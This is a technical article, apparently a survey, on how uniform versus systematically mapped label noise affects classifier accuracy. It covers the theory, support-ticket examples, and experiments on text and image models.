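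By one general measure, the two kinds of noise are equally harmful. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) measures noise by how much the labels of two true classes still differ. Its coefficient is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows of T, taken for the pair of rows where this value is largest. The coefficient is 1 for labels without noise and 0 for labels that carry no information about the true class. In the paper's lower bounds on a classifier's error, n noisy labels are equivalent to at most cn correct ones, where c is the coefficient. Both noises in the table have a coefficient of 0.7, so the company's 3,000 tickets are equivalent to at most 2,100 correctly labeled ones in either case. The two coefficients are equal for any number of equally large classes, as long as the overall noise rates match and every other class maps to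 the receiving one at the same rate. But the mapping also biases the decisions, and more data of the same kind cannot remove that bias.

The bias moves only the boundaries with account. Billing and technical both keep 70% of their probability, so the boundary between them stays where it was. But either one must lead account by more than ε/(1 − ε) in true probability to be chosen over it, where ε is the within-class rate. The required lead is 0.25 at a rate of 20%, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%. In the example the lead is only 0.2, so the decision changes to account once the within-class rate passes 16.7%, an overall rate of 11%.

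The class that receives the flipped labels can become the most probable class even if it was originally the least probable. Suppose a ticket has probabilities of 0.45 for billing, 0.40 for technical and 0.15 for account. If 30% of billing and technical labels change to account, these become 0.315, 0.28 and 0.405, and the ticket goes to account. This can happen even to a ticket that cannot belong to account. If every other department loses 30% of its labels to account, a ticket split evenly among three of those departments has a noisy probability of 0.23 for each and 0.30 for account. A catch-all label would therefore attract texts that are ambiguous between other classes, including texts that annotators would never confuse with the catch-all.

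### When the classes do not overlap

These changes all affect tickets whose text leaves some doubt about the true department. If the text makes the department certain, one pᵢ is 1 and the others are 0, so q is row i of T. The decision is correct if the diagonal entry is the largest in that row, which is also the condition for a majority vote over many labels to be correct. So as long as fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong, neither kind of noise changes any decision between classes that never overlap.

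Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the noise is class-conditional, that the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of T, and that one of the available classifiers is always right. That classifier then also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, 1 − ε, where ε is the overall noise rate.

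Ghosh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for losses other than the error count, but under stricter conditions. The loss must be symmetric and never exceed C/(K − 1), the best classifier must have an expected loss of zero on correct labels, and the diagonal entry must again be the largest in each row. They call the zero-loss condition restrictive, though it isn't needed when flips are uniform. The company's tickets don't meet it, because nobody can route every closed-account ticket correctly from its text.

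The proof by Chen and colleagues also covers classifiers that are slightly worse than the best. Such a classifier's loss in true accuracy is at most its shortfall in accuracy on noisy labels, divided by the smallest gap in T between a diagonal entry and another entry in its row. The gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the many-to-one mapping at 30% and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for uniform flips at 20%. So even without any overlap, a one-point shortfall on noisy labels can lower true accuracy by up to 2.5 points under the mapping, compared with up to 1.4 under uniform flips.

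Once there is overlap, Feng and colleagues divide the texts by whether the largest p and the largest q belong to the same class. Ignoring the noise lowers accuracy only on texts where they belong to different classes, and most of these are ambiguous. For each such text, the chance of being right falls by the difference between the true probabilities of the correct choice and the one made instead. For example, if the probability is 0.6 for billing and 0.4 for account, sending a ticket to account lowers the chance of being right by 20 percentage points.

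The loss in accuracy depends on how many tickets lie between the old boundary and the new one. For example, in a very ambiguous set of billing and account tickets, with the true probability of billing spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If annotators label 20% of billing tickets "account", accuracy drops to 73.4%. At 30% it drops to 70.4%, at 40% to 63.9%, and at 50% to 50%. The loss is the square of the distance the boundary has moved, so accuracy falls faster as the mislabeling rate rises. If the texts were all clear, accuracy would stay at 100% for every rate below 50%.

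Priebe and colleagues quote an older theorem about two classes with noise rates α and β, both below 1/2. It multiplies the lowest possible error rate by

1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β))

For a one-way mapping this equals 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 at 30%. They state it as the value the error approaches, but it can only be an upper bound, because a classifier loses no accuracy on a dataset with no texts between the two boundaries. In the evenly spread example, the error rises from 25% to 29.6%, a factor of 1.2.

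The theory therefore predicts that a mapping does more damage when the mapped classes are easier to confuse. If few tickets are ambiguous between billing and technical, labelling 30% of billing tickets "technical" should do very little damage. Labelling the same number of billing tickets "account" should do much more, since many tickets lie near the boundary between billing and account. Real mappings tend to be the damaging kind because they join classes that are easy to confuse, as does Khan and Misri's partner noise. The most direct test of the prediction is to compare measured accuracy under mappings between similar classes with accuracy under mappings between dissimilar ones.

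### Can the shift be undone?

The shift follows a known formula, so someone who knows T may be able to reverse it. T has an inverse in the many-to-one example, where billing and technical each kept 70% of their probability. Dividing their noisy probabilities, 0.35 and 0.14, by 0.7 recovers the original 0.5 and 0.2, and account gets the remaining 0.3.

This works for a partial mapping at any rate below 100%. At 90%, the classifier never chooses billing or technical, but dividing their noisy probabilities by 0.1 still recovers the true ones. The division also multiplies any error in the estimates by ten. At 100% it stops working, because every ticket is labeled "account".

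| Noise with three departments | Decisions on clear tickets stay correct | Decisions on ambiguous tickets | T has no inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | below 67% | unchanged below 67% | at 67% |
| One-to-one, around the list | below 50% | can change at any rate | never |
| Many-to-one, into account | below 50% | can change at any rate | at 100% |

Uniform label flips do not change the ideal decisions until the labels become uninformative. But a many-to-one mapping makes those decisions wrong at a 50% noise rate, even though the labels still contain enough information to recover the correct ones.

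Label swaps between two classes can also make the true class probabilities impossible to recover, even if annotators don't relabel all of either class. If annotators label 60% of billing tickets "account" and 40% of account tickets "billing", every ticket has a 40% chance of the label "billing", whichever class it belongs to. According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), the noisy probability carries no information about the true one whenever the two error rates add up to exactly 1.

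The formal results require both an inverse and a known T:

- Natarajan and colleagues treat two classes whose error rates are known and add up to less than 1. In effect, the company could keep the classifier it trained on noisy labels and move its cut-off to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. With 30% of billing tickets labelled "account", it would choose billing whenever the noisy probability exceeds 0.35 instead of 0.5.
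- Patrini and colleagues treat any number of classes and prove that building an invertible T into the training loss leads to the same best classifier as correct labels. One version of their correction works for any loss. The other is for a family that includes cross-entropy, and it needs a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.
- Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, require a fixed, known T with a left inverse, meaning another matrix that undoes it. This also covers cases where the set of possible labels differs from the set of classes, such as "billing or account, not technical". They leave out corruptions that have no left inverse.

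Patrini and colleagues warn that some invertible matrices are so close to having no inverse that small errors grow very large. Even at moderate rates, the two kinds of noise differ in how much correction can enlarge the loss. By the formula in van Rooyen and Williamson's earlier paper, a corrected loss can be up to 1.57 times as large as the original for uniform flips at 20%, and up to 1.86 times as large for the many-to-one mapping at 30%. A larger corrected loss means a weaker guarantee from the same number of tickets.

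Even when the transition matrix has no inverse, the labels can still distinguish groups of classes. If all billing tickets carry the label "account" but technical tickets keep their own, the labels only separate technical from the other two. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019), in *Learning from Indirect Observations*, treat such coarse-grained labels as one form of weak supervision, in which the true class completely determines the label. Separating the merged classes requires additional information. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (2020), which covers transitions that are unknown or have no inverse, lists joint supervision as one option. For instance, a second set of labels that merges technical with account but keeps billing apart would distinguish billing from account.

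Knowing T is the harder requirement because, as with annotators' confusion matrices, several explanations can fit the same labels. The noisy probabilities 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51 could come from a ticket that probably belongs to billing, after a 30% mapping, or from one that probably belongs to account, with no noise. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that the best decision rule cannot be identified without knowing the noise, except when there are two classes of equal size.

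Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues bound the accuracy lost when noise may change the most probable class on a share s of texts. With K classes, any method that learns from the noisy labels alone loses at least s(K − 1)/K in the worst case. Ignoring the noise loses at most about s once the data are plentiful. With three departments and a share of 10%, these bounds are 6.7 and 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a more sophisticated method can therefore gain little over ignoring the noise, and any further improvement requires knowledge about the noise.

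Such knowledge often comes from anchor points, texts that certainly belong to one class. "Please refund my last invoice" might be one for billing. If 30% of tickets with this text carry the label "account", then T(billing → account) is 0.3, because the noisy label probabilities at an anchor point are exactly the corresponding row of T. Patrini and colleagues prove that one anchor point per class is enough to recover the whole matrix, given enough data and a flexible model. But each row's estimate then depends on a single text. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this a severe vulnerability, because one badly estimated probability can make the estimated matrix very inaccurate.

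Even the exact matrix T is not enough when data are limited. Feng and colleagues used the true T to correct an image classifier's training loss. Its accuracy first rose above that of an uncorrected classifier, then fell with longer training until the two were equally poor. They attribute the fall to the network memorising individual wrong labels, which cannot happen with the unlimited data assumed here.

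## How classifiers trained on limited data absorb each kind of noise

With unlimited tickets, neither kind of noise would change the decision on a clear text, as long as fewer than half the labels in its class were wrong. But the company has only 3,000 tickets, so wrong labels can by chance outnumber right ones among texts similar to a given one, and a flexible classifier can also memorize individual wrong labels. Both problems depend on which texts are mislabeled.

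### A vote among neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the most common label among the most similar training texts. Suppose it uses 15 neighbours and there are ten classes, separated well enough that all 15 truly belong to the new text's class. Each neighbour independently has a 40% chance of being mislabelled.

Under a fixed mapping, all wrong votes go to one rival label, so the right label needs at least eight votes. The formula is the same as for a panel of annotators:

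P(right label wins) = Σ C(15, m) 0.6ᵐ 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵐ, summed over m from 8 to 15 = 0.787

Uniform flips spread the wrong votes across nine labels. The right label averages nine votes and each wrong label 0.67, so the right label often wins with seven votes or fewer. Ties count as losses in the table.

| Votes for the right label | Chance of this count | Right label loses under a mapping | Right label loses under uniform flips |
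|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 78.7% | never | never |
| 7 | 11.8% | always | 0.001% of the time |
| 6 | 6.1% | always | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% | always | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.7% | always | 23% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.2% | always | 89% |

Weighting the last column by the probability of each count and adding the results gives 0.4%, so the right label wins 99.6% of the time under uniform flips, compared with 78.7% under the mapping. The ideal decision is correct in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from having only 15 votes.

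The mapping does much less harm at lower rates. At 20%, the right label wins 99.6% of the time, the same as under uniform flips at 40%. At 40%, the mapping needs about 130 neighbours to reach 99%, and a neighbourhood that large may include texts from other classes. Uniform flips also have less of an advantage when the wrong votes are spread over fewer classes. With three departments, the right label would win about 93% of the time under uniform flips at 40%.

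Neural networks seem to behave in a similar way. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found that an image network's output probabilities roughly match the shares of the labels among nearby training images. The accuracy curves they calculated from the neighbour vote had much the same shape as those measured on real networks. Accuracy stayed high until the noise level approached 50% under a fixed mapping and 90% under uniform noise. Their uniform noise can redraw the correct label, so with ten classes a 90% noise level means 81% of labels are wrong. They present the neighbour vote as a first approximation, and the networks departed from it in places.

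### Common patterns first, exceptions later

A neural network usually fits what many examples have in common before it memorises the odd ones. The reason is easiest to see in how one step of training changes the scores that the network gives to the labels. With cross-entropy loss, an example raises the score of its own label by an amount proportional to 1 minus that label's current probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that label's probability. Averaged over a group of similar texts, the score of label j moves in proportion to

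q_j − (current probability of j)

where q_j is the share of the group that carries label j. Take ten classes, an untrained network that gives each label a probability of 0.1, and a group of texts from one class with 20% wrong labels.

| Label | First push under uniform flips | First push under a mapping |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The mapping's wrong label | −0.08 | +0.1 |
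| Each of the other eight | −0.08 | −0.1 |

Under uniform flips, training lowers the score of every wrong label from the start. A network can learn a scattered wrong label only from details that distinguish that text from similar ones, which takes longer. Under the mapping, training raises the wrong label's score from the first step, because one in five similar texts carries that label, a pattern that holds across the whole group.

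Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that a two-layer network trained on two classes with randomly flipped labels learns in two stages. Each example combines random background detail with a signal that identifies its true class. By the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, it uses the background detail to fit some of the wrong labels, and its test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. The test examples reuse background detail from the training set, which probably makes memorisation look more harmful than it would be on new data.

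Large pretrained networks follow the same order when the label errors come from people. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on the noisiest version of Wei and colleagues' human labels. In a sample of 5,000 training images, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the training data, the network's prediction differed from the given label on 39.5% of the images. After 40 passes it differed on only 0.6%, so the network had memorised nearly all the errors.

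This early resistance can persist even at extreme noise levels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for each correct one, which makes about 89% of all labels wrong, just below the 90% limit for ten classes. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. They attribute this to the random labels in a training batch pushing the network in different directions and roughly cancelling, while the correct ones add up. If the wrong labels followed a fixed mapping, they would add up too.

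Robustness to random labels takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels for 90% accuracy, and with 50 they needed 10,000. In ordinary datasets, wrong labels replace correct ones instead of being added to them, so noise also leaves the network fewer correct labels to learn from.

Another experiment used skewed noise, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Skewing the errors towards easily confused digits did slightly less harm than skewing them towards random ones. The theory of the ideal boundary predicts the opposite for ambiguous inputs, but MNIST is a weak test of it because few digits are truly ambiguous and even the skewed noise used several wrong labels for each digit.

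### What early stopping can and cannot do

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. If it works, the network learns the common patterns, and training ends before it memorises the exceptions.

Early stopping removes only part of the damage from a mapping. If annotators label 30% of billing tickets "account", even a network stopped at the best moment would send the ticket about the closed account to the account department, because the shifted proportions are the common pattern that the network learns first. If the mapping affects more than half of a class, the network first learns to predict the wrong label for that class. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that methods which rely on networks fitting correct labels first often work better on random noise than on noise that depends on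 the class or the input.

The company would also have to choose the stopping point without any correct labels. Toner and Storkey tested whether noisy held-out labels are good enough for choosing it. They trained networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions and stopped after ten passes without improvement. In 93% of the settings, stopping by noisy labels did as well as stopping by correct ones, or came within the spread of three runs.

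| Dataset, trained with cross-entropy | True accuracy without early stopping | With early stopping on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform flips | 34.2% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 37.2% | 59.5% |
| MNIST, asymmetric noise | 83.3% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Asymmetric noise here means that some wrong labels are more likely than others. The noise rates may differ between rows, so the table doesn't give a fair comparison of the two kinds of noise. Early stopping slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 under asymmetric noise, so it doesn't always help with this kind of noise.

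The model with the best accuracy on noisy labels is guaranteed to have the best true accuracy only when labels flip uniformly. In one case where this failed, Toner and Storkey moved 42% of labels between paired classes and chose a decision tree's depth by its accuracy on noisy labels. Its true accuracy was 18% below the best available. When they trained a neural network on the same data, noisy and true accuracy peaked at almost the same time. They say their theory doesn't explain why networks do so much better. As soon as a wrong label became the most likely one, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training did worse than using correct ones.

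### Errors concentrated on certain texts

So far, every text in a class has had the same chance of a wrong label. If the errors are concentrated in a group of similar texts, the neighbour vote fails for that group even when the overall noise rate is low. Suppose annotators label every complaint about late fees "account" instead of "billing". These complaints may make up only 5% of billing tickets, but a new one will have hardly any neighbours labelled "billing".

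Drory and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave one whole cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong in this way, the network's accuracy was about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when the same number of errors was scattered at random. They used early stopping throughout, but it did not prevent this drop, because the network had no correctly labelled examples in the affected cluster to learn from.

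Oyen and colleagues asked which texts are the worst to mislabel. They generated points in two dimensions from up to ten classes, some of which overlapped, and trained a small network on 100 points per class. The most harmful noise fell mainly on points far from any true boundary and gave each one the label of its most probable wrong class. It lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Near a boundary, two classes are almost equally likely, so changing a decision there has little effect on accuracy. But a false boundary deep inside a class turns decisions that were almost certainly right into wrong ones.

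Annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous texts, so real noise is probably milder than this worst case. When every point was equally likely to get a wrong label but the point's position determined which one, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy under class-to-class noise. So which texts annotators mislabel seems to matter more than how they pick the wrong label.

Oyen and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods designed to withstand label noise. They varied how many wrong labels each class could receive, choosing labels of visually similar classes. In theory, if s wrong labels are equally likely, the correct label remains the most likely until the error rate reaches s/(s + 1). The table gives true accuracy for CleanLab, a method that removes suspicious examples before training.

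| Wrong labels | 1 wrong class (limit 50%) | 2 wrong classes (limit 67%) | 5 wrong classes (limit 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses at the noise levels the theory predicts, and it starts to fall before that limit, as in the neighbour vote. Another method, which changes the loss function, lost more accuracy at 40% noise. It reached 57.4% when the wrong labels fell into one wrong class and 84.2% when they were spread across five.

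In a further version of the experiment, an image was more likely to be mislabelled if it looked like another class. Averaged over all four methods and the three settings for the number of wrong classes, this lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points at 20% noise and 1 point at 40%, so the location of the errors had little effect on real images. At 60% noise with a single wrong class, all four methods did better when the errors depended on the image. This is probably because evenly spread errors at 60% make most labels wrong in every part of a class, while uneven errors leave some parts with mostly correct labels.

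### The loss of a wrong label

How badly a wrong label fits can be calculated for a model that has learned the common patterns and memorised nothing. For a clear text, such a model gives each label the probability with which it occurs in that class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label in the dataset:

correct label: −ln(1 − ε)

wrong label under a fixed mapping: −ln ε

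wrong label under uniform flips: −ln(ε/(K − 1))

With ten classes this gives the following losses, where ε is the rate within the class.

| Wrong labels in the class | Correct label | Wrong label, fixed mapping | Wrong label, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 5.19 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 3.81 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.89 |

With K classes, the loss on a wrong label is always ln(K − 1) higher under uniform flips than under mapped ones, or 2.20 higher for ten classes. At low noise rates this difference hardly matters, because both kinds of error have a much higher loss than correct labels. At a 40% noise rate, a mapped error has less than twice the loss of a correct label, and at 50% the two losses are equal.

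Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that among examples with the same given label, the correctly labeled ones have the smaller loss if each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row and column. T is the matrix of probabilities that each true class receives each label. A real model only approximates these probabilities, but the ordering is still guaranteed if no predicted probability is off by more than half the difference between the two relevant entries of T. With ten classes and 40% noise, the allowed error is 0.28 when wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, but only 0.10 when all of a class's wrong labels name the same other class.

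Ambiguous texts make mapped errors harder to spot. Even without noise, the ticket about the closed account belongs in the account category only 41% of the time, and when it does, its correct label has a loss of 0.89. A mislabelled clear ticket under a 40% mapping has almost the same loss, 0.92, so a filter that discards high-loss examples would treat the two alike. If the classifier memorises its training data, the loss of every training label moves towards zero, which removes the gap between correct and incorrect labels.

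### Linear models and pretrained transformers

A linear text classifier gives each word one weight per department and adds up the weights. It has fewer ways than a neural network to make an exception for a single ticket, but it can often still memorise every label when there are more distinct words than tickets. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that early learning followed by memorisation occurs even in simple linear models when the inputs have many dimensions.

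Simple models are not necessarily robust to random errors. In the MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per correct one, a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, reached about 40% accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 91%. Linear models also have no special protection against a systematic label mapping, since a few word weights can easily express a shift that affects a whole class.

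Pretrained transformers start with knowledge of language, which should help them find the common pattern quickly. They also have ample capacity to memorise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites Tänzer and colleagues, who found that the language encoder BERT went through three phases when learning to recognise names from noisy labels: fitting, settling and memorisation. The 2026 study flipped a share of the training labels, then fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative.

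| Model | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With two classes, uniform flips and a one-to-one mapping are the same, and equal flip rates below 50% do not move the ideal boundary. The losses at a 40% flip rate must therefore come from limited data and how the models were trained. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points mean little here.

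The study trained all of GPT-2's weights, but for the other two models it trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Earlier work it cites found adapters generally more robust to label noise and attributed this to their limited capacity to memorise. Qwen2 still fell to 57.7% with adapters, so they do not always protect a model from label noise.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that memorisation makes label errors harder to detect in text than in images. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3 on text datasets with about 40% wrong labels. At the end of training, a wrongly labelled example had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one in less than 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The average for their image models was 84%.

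## Accuracy under fixed-mapping and random noise at equal rates

A researcher can compare the two kinds of noise directly by training the same classifier twice on the same texts, with the same number of wrong labels, and changing only which wrong label each mislabeled text receives. Khan and Misri did this with Laya at a noise level of 20%. Replacing labels uniformly at random lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing them with the option most easily confused with the original lowered it by 7.4 points.

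### Laya with a fifth of its labels wrong

The training rows cover seven tasks, including sorting messages into twelve support topics, routing messages in several languages and rating urgency on three levels. In the twelve-topic task, the mapping relabels login questions as password questions, while uniform flips relabel them at random as any of the other eleven topics. Khan and Misri tested every model on 1,065 new messages whose labels they did not corrupt. They also trained a linear classifier, which assigns weights to words and short strings of letters, on the same corrupted labels.

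| Training labels | Laya's accuracy | Linear classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| Uniform flips, 10% | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| Uniform flips, 20% | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Confusable partner, 20% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Uniform flips, 40% | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Confusable partner, 40% | no run | about 51% |

Fixed-mapping noise at 20% lowered Laya's accuracy nearly as much as uniform flips did at 40%. The small loss at 10% could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. Both losses at 20% are too large to be explained by chance. The 4-point difference between them is about 2.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. A paired test would probably be more precise because both models were tested on the same messages.

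None of this accounts for variation between training runs, and each noisy version of Laya was trained only once. Four runs with clean labels on all the rows differed by just 0.1 points, but two on 564 rows differed by 2.3. Nobody has measured the spread between runs with noisy labels. The linear classifier is a useful check because Khan and Misri trained it three times per condition. The mapping lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points more than uniform flips did at 20% noise, and by 15.6 points more at 40%. The theory predicts that this gap will widen as a mapping approaches its 50% limit.

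When 20% of labels were flipped uniformly at random, Laya lost about half as much accuracy as the linear classifier. When the errors followed a fixed mapping instead, the additional loss was similar for both models, 4.0 points against 3.2. Pretraining seems to have made Laya more robust to wrong labels in general, but not to the additional effect of a fixed mapping.

Net accuracy understates how many decisions changed. Retraining Laya on clean labels with a different random seed changed 9.5% of its decisions, uniform flips at 20% changed 10.9%, and the fixed mapping changed 13.9%. The mapping turned about 107 right answers into wrong ones and about 28 wrong answers into right ones, compared with 68 and 32 under uniform flips. The clean model's least confident answers were the most likely to change. This fits the prediction that a shifted boundary mainly affects ambiguous texts, although low-confidence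 answers would change easily under almost any disturbance.

Judged by Laya's stated probabilities, the mapping looks like the milder noise:

| Training labels | Mean probability of the chosen option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 93.5% | 86.9% |
| Uniform flips, 20% | 71.2% | 83.5% |
| Confusable partner, 20% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

Both kinds of noise lowered confidence by about the same amount, as expected, since a correct label on a clear text keeps a probability of about 0.8 under either. The mapping lowered accuracy more than uniform flips did, which brought it closer to the reduced confidence. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and accuracy over groups of predictions, was 7.0 points for the clean model, 8.9 under the mapping and 13.1 under uniform flips. Laya's trainer may have contributed to this, since it adjusts the probabilities on a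 slice of the training rows that also contained wrong labels.

Khan and Misri also estimate how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as the noisy data. On their fitted curve of accuracy against clean data, the 2,818 rows with 20% uniform flips are equivalent to about 1,098 clean rows, and with the mapping to about 455. These are rough figures from single runs. Uniform flips lowered accuracy more when data were scarce: by 5.6 points with half the rows, compared with 3.4 with all of them. Accuracy at half size was 79.7%, about the same as with the mapping and all the rows. Khan and Misri did not run the mapping at half size.

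Khan and Misri regard the 4-point gap as an overestimate, if anything, because they chose the partners by looking at clean models' answers to the test messages. This involved only about thirty choices, but any effect would have made the mapping more harmful to those messages.

However, the pooled gap may understate the difference for classifiers with many classes, because four of the seven tasks, with 638 of the 1,065 test messages, have only three options. In those tasks, uniform flips send half of the wrong labels to the confusable partner, so the two kinds of noise differ much less than they do with twelve topics. The individual tasks can't settle this, since a change of under five points on the smaller ones could come from a different seed.

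All the messages are synthetic, and the same language model wrote the training and test sets. Messages generated for the same answer tend to resemble each other, so results on real tickets could differ under either kind of noise.

### Did a second labeller make the mapped mistakes?

The fixed mapping matters only if labellers actually make those errors. Khan and Misri had a language model from another family relabel the test messages, and its labels differed from the reference labels on 37 of them, or 3.5%. Of these, 33 were on questions with a list of named options. In 18 cases, the model's label was the one that the mapping pairs with the reference label, compared with about nine expected from random choice.

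The count of 18 is inflated because the contested messages helped determine the partners. When each message is left out of the map used to score it, 16 matches remain. When all 33 are left out together, 11 remain, and the 95% interval for that share (20% to 50%) includes the 27% expected from random picks. If the disagreements are a mix of pure mapping and uniform picks, roughly 30% of them follow the mapping based on 16 matches, or roughly 9% based on 11. The disagreements lean somewhat towards the confusable partner, but 33 are too few to determine how much.

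Khan and Misri estimate that, at a 3.5% noise rate, accuracy falls by 0.1 points with uniform errors and 1.3 points with mapped ones, assuming that the loss grows linearly with the noise rate. Both labellers were language models, so these estimates are not evidence about the pattern of human errors.

### Concentration and confusability

Laya's extra accuracy loss under the fixed mapping could come from the concentration of errors or from the similarity between classes. The mapping gives all of a class's errors the same wrong label, so it takes fewer errors for that label to become the most common one among similar texts. The wrong label may also belong to a class that is easily confused with the correct one, in which case more texts lie near the decision boundary that the errors shift.

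| | Wrong labels spread over several classes | Wrong labels all on one class |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without regard to similarity | Uniform flips | An arbitrary fixed partner |
| Chosen for similarity | Several similar classes | The most confusable partner |

Khan and Misri ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Comparing flips to an arbitrary partner with uniform flips would isolate the effect of concentration, and comparing them with flips to the most confusable partner would isolate the effect of confusability. Other experiments cover the two missing cells, but they use different models and data, so their losses can't simply be subtracted from Laya's.

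### Arbitrary partners in an older benchmark

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Learning for Text Classification*, compared five types of noise on several text datasets. Their "pairflip" noise replaces each label it corrupts with the next class in the list, whatever that class is. Their formula for uniform flips gives probabilities that sum to less than 1, but their worked example with four classes has exactly 20% wrong labels at the 20% level, so the pairflip and uniform noise rates appear to match.

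The table covers TREC, which has about 5,000 questions in six classes, and AG-News, which has about 110,000 news items in four. Each figure is the average true accuracy of five training methods designed to withstand noise. The benchmark does not include an ordinary classifier.

| Wrong labels | TREC, uniform | TREC, half of each | TREC, next class | AG-News, uniform | AG-News, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
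| 10% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| 20% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| 30% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| 40% | 76.1% | 73.4% | 60.3% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| 60% | 64.5% | 49.0% | 24.7% | 59.4% | 20.1% |

At a 10% noise rate, fixed-mapping and uniform noise give almost the same accuracy. At 20%, fixed-mapping noise lowers accuracy by 1.9 points more than uniform noise on TREC and 0.4 points more on AG-News, both well below Laya's 4.0-point gap. This suggests that concentrating each class's wrong labels in one other class has little effect by itself at these rates, and that much of Laya's extra loss came from choosing a confusable class. This evidence is weak because noise-resistant training may hide part of the effect, and shifting labels along the class list can pair two similar topics by chance.

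From 40% on, concentrating the errors is clearly enough to reduce accuracy substantially. At that rate the correct label is still the most common one in every class, yet the five methods average 60.3% accuracy on TREC under the mapping, against 76.1% under uniform flips. Under the mapping, a method that trains two networks on each other's low-loss examples fell to 53.6%, while one that changes the loss function stayed at 73.0%. Selecting examples by low loss works poorly here because at 40% the loss of a mapped error is not far above that of a correct label.

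The "half of each" column is closest to the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected. At 40% noise, its accuracy is only 2.7 points below that for uniform flips. With six classes, the correct label in this mixture remains the most common until 62.5% of labels are wrong, compared with 50% for the pure mapping. Scattering a modest share of the errors therefore makes a mapping much less harmful at the same overall error rate.

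The averages leave out two methods that train a model of the noise alongside the classifier. These methods scored 87.5% and 88.4% on AG-News with 60% of labels moved to the next class, almost the same as under uniform flips. Liu and colleagues suggest that the methods recognise wrong labels by their loss, but that can't explain the result. At 60%, the wrong label is more common than the correct one in each class, so it should have the lower loss, and the noisy labels alone can't be used to tell that the rarer label is correct.

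Liu and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors in Chinese hotel reviews that ten experts had checked. When these errors made up 20% of the training data, one method scored 66.0%, compared with 71.5% for uniform flips at the same rate. At 25%, the scores were 63.1% and 71.0%. The reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so a wrong label can only be the other class, and concentration can't explain the gap. Either the errors fell on texts where mislabeling does more harm, or the two classes had different error rates. Liu and colleagues also count reviews on which the experts couldn't agree as natural errors, and some of those may have no correct label.

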